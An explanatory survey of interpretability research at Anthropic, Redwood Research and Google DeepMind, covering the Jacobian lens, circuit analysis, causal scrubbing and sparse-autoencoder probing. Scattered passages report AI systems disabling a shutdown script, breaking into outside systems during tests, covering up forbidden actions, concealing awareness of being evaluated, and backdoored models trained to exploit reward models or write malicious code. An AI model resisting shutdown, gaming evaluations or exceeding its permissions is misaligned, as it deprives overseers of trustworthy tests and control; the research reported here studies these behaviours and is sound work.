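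The circuit results and the auditing game had made Amodei more confident. He acknowledged that people had found only a few circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. He also thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

Yet Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. Taken literally, his forecasts put the reliable scan in 2030 at the earliest, three or more years after the systems that would most need it. He hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, which they could spend on interpretability before building such systems. But that lead would be too short unless the scan came sooner than he predicted. So someone who shared all of Amodei's optimism about networks could still conclude that the team should look for something it could use earlier.

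### Reading words that the model has not written

By July 2026 the team had the Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates an activation into words the model is disposed to output, now or later. This method is less complete than a full list of features but much quicker to use.

At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W_U converts the list into a score for each possible next token. To build the lens for an earlier layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the activation h_ℓ at position t would alter the final list, h_final, at that position and each later position t′. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix,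 J_ℓ, and use it in place of all the remaining layers:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-ranked words form a short list. The averaging matters because, on a single prompt, an activation's effect on the output depends heavily on how the model is using it. Averaging over many prompts isolates the activation's general tendency to make the model say a given word.

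In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer, and when the researchers swapped the directions for soccer and rugby, the model said "rugby".

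The researchers defined the lens by its effect on words, so some connection with the model's output is bound to appear. They therefore split the model's representation of each concept into a small part that lens directions could express and a remainder that held about 93% of the variance. When they repeated the swaps with each part at equal strength, the small part brought the substitute into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when they also prevented it from feeding back into the lens directions in later layers. This control is the best reason to think that the lens picks out a special part of the representation and not just any information about the concept.

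Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls this small part of the model's activity the J-space. It holds no more than about 25 words at any moment and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance. A model with its J-space suppressed can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe the brain uses to share information among its specialised processes. The paper stresses that the model's workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it.

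In the terms of the 2022 toy model, the lens directions would be a subset of the network's features, one for each token in its vocabulary. The lens therefore reads only the features that come with a label, instead of listing every feature. It cannot directly show concepts that take more than one token to express, and it produces little readable output in roughly the first third of the layers. Some of the noise in the original version came from text positions that distorted the average. In October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described a later version that discards most of these positions by grouping similar activations and fitting a separate matrix to each group.

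The lens's value for safety work depends on whether a dangerous plan would appear in the tenth of the activity that the lens can read. The findings on reasoning suggest that an elaborate plan would, but that a habit that needs no deliberation might not. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. These results are encouraging, although the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

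The researchers also used the idea to change a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train its conduct in the uninterrupted task. Its conduct improved anyway, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. When the researchers removed those directions, most of the improvement disappeared. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection about training against a detector, because the new words were affecting the model's actions. It does not address a more capable model that has a reason to hide its plans.

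In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The objective resembles that of an SAE, but the activation is encoded as text instead of a short list of features. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so a description could be plausible but wrong. The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other means.

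In an automated version of the auditing game, AI agents given these descriptions did better than agents without them. The agents with descriptions could also succeed without seeing the altered model's training data, which all the successful human teams in 2025 had access to.

### The change of priorities in December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had substantially shifted its focus over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025),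 after disappointing results with SAEs on practical tasks.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to, which OpenAI had also reported for Astra. This finding about networks makes a tool that can inspect activations soon more valuable, even if the tool is rough, but it does not make networks look any less readable.

Another reason is that there are now real incidents to explain. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions. Twenty months later, Lindsey listed cases of AI systems attacking real people and computers, and trying to cover up forbidden actions. In several of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that year, Claude models broke into outside systems after testers had told them they were in a simulation. How worrying this is depends partly on whether the models believed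 the testers. Investigators have to work out what the model was thinking at the time, and they cannot wait for a complete account of the network. The team also wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

These reasons are mostly about urgency. New opportunities also contributed, because a team with only SAEs and attribution graphs would have found it harder to promise results within months. Lindsey does not argue that networks lack readable parts. In terms of the earlier example of two research groups, quick, partial work became more valuable, which can change the choice of project even if the probability that networks are readable stays the same.

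The team's stated reasons for changing direction may not be complete. By late 2026 it had known for years that its dictionaries missed many features and that covering a whole model would be enormously expensive. If attribution graphs had explained nine prompts in ten instead of one in four, full understanding would have been a more useful route to the same investigations, and the team might have kept pursuing it. Slow progress probably made the change easier, though it is hard to say by how much. The older tools are still in use, and in June 2026 a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a new type of SAE.

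Two months before Lindsey's update, Nick Cammarata, Olah's former colleague on the Clarity team and now at Goodfire, defended the goal of full understanding. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1's confusing neurons. If he is right about language models too, Anthropic spent years building dictionaries to untangle networks that people could have read directly. Even then, Lindsey's reasons for wanting results within months would be just as strong.

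## Redwood Research: testing circuit explanations and moving on

Redwood Research, a small AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, began reverse engineering neural networks in late 2021, after Olah's team at Anthropic had shown it unpublished work on transformers. Within about a year it had explained one behaviour of a real language model in detail and invented a way to score such explanations. Its researchers found the scores disappointing and turned to other work in 2023.

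Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, had worked at MIRI and helped Christiano develop iterated amplification. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), he and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt recalled that interpretability had seemed promising to them and that Christiano had thought it a reasonable choice. Shlegeris had also believed it suited his talent for inventing mathematical concepts. If it succeeded completely, developers could audit models as Olah hoped. In the meantime, Redwood's researchers thought they could explain how a small language model makes ordinary choices between words.

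### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, does the same. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Shlegeris had urged the team to find the biggest circuit ever. They chose this task partly because a simple method solves it: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

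The team worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one attention head's contribution to a later component with its contribution from a similar sentence about three unrelated people. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, that head mattered, and the team then looked for the heads that influenced it. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

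| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Previous token heads | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Induction heads | Use that mark to find the first "John" by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
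| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers are switched off |

To test the circuit as a whole, the team switched off every head outside it by fixing each head's output at an average value. The full model scored "Mary" 3.56 points above "John" on average, and the circuit alone kept 87% of that gap. The team also used the explanation to predict a weakness: if the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, while an extra mention of John did no harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found this weakness without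 knowing about the circuit.

### What the circuit left out

When the team switched off all three name movers, the gap between the names fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Anyone relying on this test alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

The backups also showed that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without including everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did when the team removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 points apart, nearly the whole original gap. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the intact model more closely than the 26-head circuit did, although the team knew it was missing parts.

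The team had also studied only attention heads. GPT-2 small could not do the task without the layers of neurons between them, and nobody had worked out what those layers contributed. The team could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the words they do.

The circuit is still good evidence that a language model trained on ordinary text has parts with recognisable functions. It is weaker evidence that most of a model's behaviour could be explained the same way, since the team picked a task with a simple solution and still left a good deal unexplained.

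### Causal scrubbing

Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to score a whole explanation with a single number. An explanation implies which activations a researcher can swap without changing the result.

One test case was a small transformer that classified strings of brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". According to Redwood's explanation, only three attention heads mattered to the final answer. It held that two of them checked whether the string began with an opening bracket and had as many opening brackets as closing ones, while the third checked whether opening brackets ever outnumbered closing ones when the string was read from right to left.

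The test goes as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a diagram of steps, and match each step to a part of the network.
2. For each part, work out which inputs the explanation treats as equivalent. Both "(())" and "())(" begin with an opening bracket and contain two of each kind, so the first two heads should be doing the same thing on both. Only the third head should tell them apart.
3. Replace each part's activations with those from a randomly chosen equivalent input, working back from the output and making all the swaps together. Parts that the explanation calls irrelevant can take activations from any input.
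4. Measure how much of the network's performance survives:

share recovered = (baseline error − error after swaps) / (baseline error − original error)

For the brackets, the baseline is the network's error measured against shuffled labels. A perfect explanation would score 100%, because none of the swaps would matter. The first and second claims together scored 88%, the first and third 84%, and all three 72%.

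Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The swaps raised the network's error from 0.0003 to 1.22. A program that ignored the brackets and always predicted a 26% chance of balance, the true proportion in the data, would have had an error of only 0.57. Redwood still considered the explanation meaningful, because the network's predictions are extremely confident and each mistake therefore adds a lot to the error.

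The other main test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "Dursley" after a second "Vernon" in text that has already mentioned "Vernon Dursley". In a two-layer model, the standard explanation recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction was likely to help. Redwood then revised the explanation so that the head could match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive more information through the first layer. It also accounted separately for three first-layer heads. With these changes, the explanation recovered 86% of performance.

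That improvement suggests that the model did have structure and that the first explanation of it was too simple. But the score also tends to rise when an explanation is less specific, because it then permits fewer swaps. The claim that everything in the network matters permits no swaps, so it would score 100% without explaining anything. A high score is therefore impressive only if the explanation is also specific.

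The method has other limitations. If two properties always occur together in the data, it cannot show which one a component detects. Leaving components out can also make an explanation look better than it is. For example, the negative name movers reduce the model's preference for the right name, so ignoring them can make the rest of the circuit look more complete.

A few months after publication, one of the Redwood researchers admitted they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the actual scores could mean either that the explanations were good enough for alignment work or that they were so incomplete that they were almost useless.

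### "Is" or "was"

Greenblatt tried a harder kind of problem, asking how language models with two to four layers predict whether the next word will be "is" or "was". He picked this problem because the distinction accounts for a relatively large part of such a model's prediction error, not because he expected a neat answer. He rewrote the models as sums of terms, starting with the effects of single words, then of pairs and larger combinations, and read a great deal of web text to work out what each term did.

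Greenblatt found a huge number of small rules of thumb. Some words made "is" a more likely prediction, capital letters changed how much weight those words received, and other terms corrected the total. He saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model. Redwood never published most of this work, so outsiders cannot check how thorough it was. Greenblatt also warned that results from such small models might not fully transfer to larger ones. Still, the work addresses the complaint that researchers study only the behaviours they expect to understand.

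Shlegeris and Greenblatt came to doubt that networks have natural units above the level of their basic operations. A biologist can treat a protein as a unit because its atoms are bonded together and interact far more with each other than with the rest of the cell. Shlegeris thinks nothing comparable holds groups of activations together, so such units probably don't exist in a neural network. His argument is based on how networks are built. The name movers seem to count against it, since they look like units with a specific function, but Redwood can cite everything the circuit left out in response.

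### Why Redwood stopped

In December 2022 Redwood was running a training programme in mechanistic interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris wondered whether the subject deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and grew more sceptical. He and Greenblatt considered what people might use a model's internals for, and usually found an easier way to do the same thing without an explanation a person could understand. When they tried to detect hidden triggers in models, simple methods worked better than the sophisticated ones inspired by causal scrubbing.

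A year later they debated the matter with Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a large model might have to account for about 99% of its performance. He roughly estimated that an explanation accounting for less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. Such an explanation might cover only what GPT-3.5 could already do, and miss the abilities that make the stronger model dangerous.

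Nanda found this interesting but thought the important differences between the two models lay in a few places, which researchers could perhaps explain without accounting for everything else. He also suspected that some of the missing performance came from clumsy experiments, since swapping activations can put a network into states it never normally enters. He thought induction heads already showed that models were not an incomprehensible mess. Greenblatt's argument is strongest against anyone who wants to certify that a model contains no dangerous plan, since catching only some of these plans requires explaining much less of the model.

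Shlegeris later wrote that causal scrubbing's negative results "led to us abandoning work on interpretability a few months later". So findings about networks helped change Redwood's direction, whereas MIRI changed its plans for other reasons. The results were evidence against short, complete explanations of what language models do, but much weaker evidence against the existence of separable parts, because a low score can result from a poor explanation as easily as from a disorderly network.

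Redwood's leaders also had reasons for moving on that did not depend on what networks contain. Shlegeris decided that their strength was thinking about how AI development would go and finding modest measures that a hurried company might adopt, and ambitious interpretability made little use of that skill. He and Greenblatt both thought they had directed their research badly, and Greenblatt regretted spending so long on infrastructure. In the podcast, Greenblatt also said that mechanistic interpretability was very unlikely to solve most safety problems at its historical pace, especially if powerful AI arrived as soon as many people at Anthropic expected. It is unclear how much timing had influenced him in 2022.

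Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all. He also cites Redwood's strengths in other areas as a reason for leaving it, so better scores might only have delayed the move. Redwood's later work concentrated on safety measures meant to hold even if nobody can understand the models' internals.

### Which of the failures later work has repaired

Lawrence Chan, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, replied to Shlegeris that the method had also produced good scores. Chan had applied his own version to the published explanation of how a small transformer does modular addition, and the explanation scored well. The result shows that a nearly complete explanation is possible for a network that performs a single mathematical task, but it doesn't show that one is possible for a language model.

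Researchers have since explained part of what the indirect-object circuit left unexplained. One of its negative name movers has a more general function called copy suppression. When the model is about to repeat an earlier word, the head lowers that word's score. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* reports that this account explained 77% of the head's effect across ordinary text, not just sentences about Mary and John. A more specific version explained only 30% to 40%, which the Redwood side did not accept as a complete explanation.

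Finding circuits also takes less manual work now. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit, helped develop ACDC, a program that searches for the components behind a behaviour. People still have to work out what each component does. Anthropic's attribution graphs can trace steps through the layers of neurons that Wang's team set aside, but they would not answer the question about the S-inhibition heads' attention.

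Other researchers have continued to test circuit explanations. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits, checking whether each preserves the model's behaviour, confines it to a small part of the model and contains nothing unnecessary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to study the prompts in the indirect-object task that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The original circuit for that task is now so well known that GPT-5 described its main parts in an answer printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), though it credited the discovery to Anthropic. An AI agent that appears to rediscover the circuit may therefore only be recalling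 it from training.

None of this work meets Greenblatt's 99% standard for a large language model. The more successful reply has been that a tool can be useful without meeting that standard. Greenblatt accepts that Anthropic's auditing games used model internals, but he points out that noticing a few active features was enough and that weaker tools would plausibly have worked too. He sees more promise in training a decoder to translate a model's internal reasoning, an idea close to the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic published in 2026. Nanda had also lowered his ambitions by 2025. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin said that Nanda had moved from hoping for full reverse engineering to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many.

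## Google DeepMind: measuring sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

Neel Nanda defended mechanistic interpretability in a 2023 debate with Redwood's leaders. Within two years, his team at Google DeepMind had reached some of the same conclusions as Redwood. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few features. It then tested whether SAEs outperformed simpler tools on useful tasks, and usually they did not.

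### A partial circuit and a lookup table

By 2023, researchers had found circuits only in language models far smaller than the best ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for one in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They hoped that such work would help people detect deceptive models and strengthen oversight methods such as debate, which one of them, Geoffrey Irving, had helped invent.

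Google DeepMind researchers studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which requires a model to retrieve the relevant facts and identify the letter of the correct answer. Versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored about 25% on a standard test, no better than guessing, while the full model scored 68%. The researchers examined only how the model identified the letter, not how it retrieved the facts.

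The methods that Wang's team had used on GPT-2 small still worked. Just 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 layers of neurons) accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the model's choice of the right letter. Some of these heads attended from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copied it.

The team guessed that these heads detected a position in a list, such as "third item". They compressed the relevant information into three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. The compressed version also worked when they changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, it recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads used something partly general and partly tied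 to the letters A to D. Finding the important components had scaled to a large model much better than explaining them.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the basketball player, so the model has to combine them. Early attention layers do this, and several layers of neurons then turn the name into a representation from which a probe can read the sport. But the team could not trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to one layer, and found no meaningful intermediate steps.

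Nanda and colleagues suspected there were none to find, because no rule can shorten a list of 1,500 athletes and their sports. They became less hopeful about fully reverse engineering a model and recommended studying how models represent facts instead of how they compute them. They suggested several tools for this, including SAEs, which Anthropic had tried on a tiny transformer that October.

### A year of improving the wrong number

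In 2024 the team designed new kinds of SAE and released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The team measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations from a given number of active features. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be, or what new things a lower error would let people do.

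The team therefore chose to test SAEs on detecting harmful requests, a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability and on which SAEs ought to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should be less prone to this, provided the features represent concepts the model actually uses, such as danger or violence. It should then work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

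### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, text designed to trick a model into complying. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that were not in the training data.

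The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

No single SAE feature could separate even the training prompts well. Probes that combined about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the activations as rebuilt by the original Gemma Scope SAE. Compared with probes trained on the real activations, these scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding information that mattered for the task.

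SAEs did help find flaws in the data. In an early version of the experiment, the SAE probe relied heavily on a feature for question marks, which showed the researchers that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. The clean-up also helped the ordinary probe, so SAEs contributed to its near-perfect score.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. Smith and colleagues said their own results would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them. The team did not rule out returning to SAEs and still expected them to be useful for investigating mysterious failures.

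### Other tests of SAEs in 2025

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. The test was not fully independent, because Nanda was the senior author. The team imagined a practitioner who picks whichever of five ordinary methods does best on validation data, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on fresh data.

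With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average when there were few examples or when one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons, they also failed to beat ordinary probes when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on unfamiliar data. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the prompts because it did not respond to the French phrase.

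An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that combined information from every word of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues first got a similar result. On 19.6% of tasks, their combined SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last word. When they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine words too, the SAE probes won on only 8.7% of tasks.

The probing results also supported Nanda's complaint about 2024. Among eight SAE designs from the previous two years, the newer ones made only slightly better probes, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded in a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that accurate reconstruction may not be a great proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

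Paulo and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, tested whether training an SAE twice would produce the same features in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another, and counted the two as shared if their directions were similar enough. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. On a much smaller model, two SAEs shared 42%, and even among nine SAEs, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

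Many of the features that appeared only once were easy to interpret, so any single SAE misses some interpretable features. An older type of SAE gave more consistent results, with more than 90% of features shared in some earlier studies of GPT-2. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reported that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied SAEs to trained transformers and to transformers with random weights. It found that the automatic scores researchers use to judge whether features are readable were similar for both. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives, so an SAE could find features that respond to particular words. A high score therefore does not show that a feature is part of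 anything the network learned to do. Researchers get better evidence by changing a feature and observing the effect on the output, as Anthropic did with its Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### What the failures count against

The ordinary probe's success is evidence that the model's activations have some structure. A single direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, even when the harmful prompts were disguised in ways absent from the probe's training data, so the separation probably wasn't just an accident of that data. But this doesn't show that harmful intent is one of the parts the model computes with, because the direction could be a mixture of many concepts.

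Smith and colleagues considered that harmful intent might depend on dozens of concepts, or on the subjective judgement of whoever labelled the prompts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do badly with 20 features. Alternatively, the model could have a few suitable concepts that the SAE missed or distorted. The SAE might also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, so limiting a probe to a few features would not steer it towards the real ones. The team suspected a mixture of these causes. The information lost in reconstruction is the clearest evidence that the SAE caused at least part of the problem.

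The task also favoured ordinary probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had thousands of labelled examples. Nanda concluded that SAEs lose to simple methods in this situation but are "pretty great" when people need ideas about what a model is doing. For instance, his team's students were using SAEs to study false answers when they came across features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. To train a probe for this, they would have had to think of looking for it first. Strengthening or weakening the features could make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar, or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

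However, SAEs are not always necessary even for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could also expose accidental patterns in a dataset, if researchers looked at which other texts activated the probes most.

The disagreement between training runs is more worrying for anyone who expects one correct list of features. If the runs disagree because the list is very long and each SAE finds a different sample of it, larger SAEs should overlap more, since each would cover more of the list. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs overlapped less, although these may have needed more training, which did increase overlap. They concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. That leaves open whether another method could find a more stable division.

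These results bear mostly on one of the four questions about readable networks, which is whether researchers can find the parts. They should greatly reduce confidence that current SAEs can do so. They are much weaker evidence against the existence of the parts, because a poor tool would have produced many of the same failures even if the parts exist.

### The pragmatic vision

In July 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that he had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He no longer expected researchers to understand AI systems deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy very powerful ones. He now wanted several imperfect safeguards, so that one might catch a problem another missed.

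The team set out its new approach that December in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It recommends that researchers choose a goal that would help AGI go well, called a North Star, and then a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, the task might be to find an aim that colleagues have planted in a current model. A proxy task is good only if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal. They have to keep checking that this is still true, because a lie detector that detects only a model thinking "I should lie now" could pass a test and still miss strategic deception.

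The team recommends trying simple methods before complicated ones. For example, it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut the model down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers first read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. They then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. The same fix did not always work on some OpenAI coding models that another group tested, so confusion may not explain every such case.

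The team also considered how much its approach depends on two of its other beliefs. One is that the main aim of the work is to make AGI go well, and the other is that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team thought that either belief was enough to justify part of the approach, and that it would work in roughly the same way even if it had different goals. Even if AGI were 20 years away, the team would want frequent feedback, but it particularly valued work that could pay off in two to five years because AGI might arrive that soon.

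Neither belief is about what networks contain, but some of the team's reasons for changing direction were findings about networks. SAEs kept leaving large errors. Networks also compensated when researchers switched off a component, as GPT-2 small's backup heads had done, which made experiments hard to interpret. The team also saw new opportunities, because newer models showed behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they were being tested, and researchers had become better at planting such behaviour in models for study.

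### When Claude recognised the tests

The team's main example came from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at noticing when someone was testing it, and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness by steering. In its simplest form, the method takes the model's activation a on a prompt that says it is in a test, and its activation b on a similar prompt that says it is talking to a real user. Whatever the prompts have in common cancels out in the difference a − b, which leaves a direction associated with being tested. During the evaluation, researchers subtract some multiple c of that direction from each activation h:

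h′ = h − c(a − b)

Measured misalignment rose to roughly 8% when the awareness was partly suppressed. The best method anyone found was steering with a direction from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. A year earlier, the DeepMind researchers would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

The 8% does not measure how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use. The DeepMind team considered such tests highly contrived. Subtracting the direction might also have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, if the direction contained something related to misbehaviour. The team didn't think this had happened, but listed it as something researchers should check. The experiment is still good evidence that the original 0% could not be trusted.

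The project is weaker evidence for starting from a proxy task. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful along the way. DeepMind's team allows this kind of exploration but tells researchers to limit it, ideally to two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they have found. Lindsey's students spent a month or two on another project without a clear goal before they found a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character.

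### Objections from people who want understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the new approach puts interpretability researchers at a disadvantage, because they do the extra work of studying a network's internals but others judge their results against methods that don't require it. It predicts that the projects that survive will be those that improve a metric, whether or not they teach anyone how a model works. Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which can produce a useful description of an activation without showing which part of the activation led to it.

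The DeepMind team had partly anticipated this objection. A proxy task can be a prediction that would fail if the researchers had misunderstood the model. For instance, if they claim that one direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing it should make the model comply. Olah's hand-built curve detectors would pass this kind of test, even though they met no practical need. The objection is stronger against the team's call for researchers to compare a method with simpler ones, because an incomplete explanation of a network may do worse in every such comparison and still be a necessary step towards a complete one.

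In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that people can rarely say in advance how an important discovery will be useful. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have planned their work around its effects in the next ten years. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from partial improvements. Both claims could be true, which leaves the question of how many researchers should do each kind of work.

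*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a similar case to Ngo's at a conference workshop that month. Bau's example was Galileo's telescope. Venetian glassmakers sold spectacles, and the city's senate was impressed by Galileo's improved telescope because it showed distant ships hours earlier. Nobody had a practical reason to point it at the sky, where Galileo found the moons of Jupiter. A reader pointed out that Galileo already cared about whether the Earth orbits the Sun, and Bau agreed that some questions matter more than others. Practical work also deserves some credit, since Galileo built his telescope after hearing about a Dutch spectacle-maker's spyglass.

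Another worry is that tasks on today's models may favour methods that will stop working. One commenter gave the example of starting a model's answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is", and letting it continue. This can reveal secrets now, but a more capable model might recognise the trick. Researchers who chose their tools by current results could abandon a slower method that would have kept working for longer.

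The team conceded that it could not rule out ambitious reverse engineering succeeding with more time and investment, and it wanted some people to continue that work. But it argued that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical tasks, because too many already preferred work driven by curiosity. Leo Gao published his defence of ambitious reverse engineering four days later. The team did not abandon SAEs, and released a second Gemma Scope collection before the end of the month.

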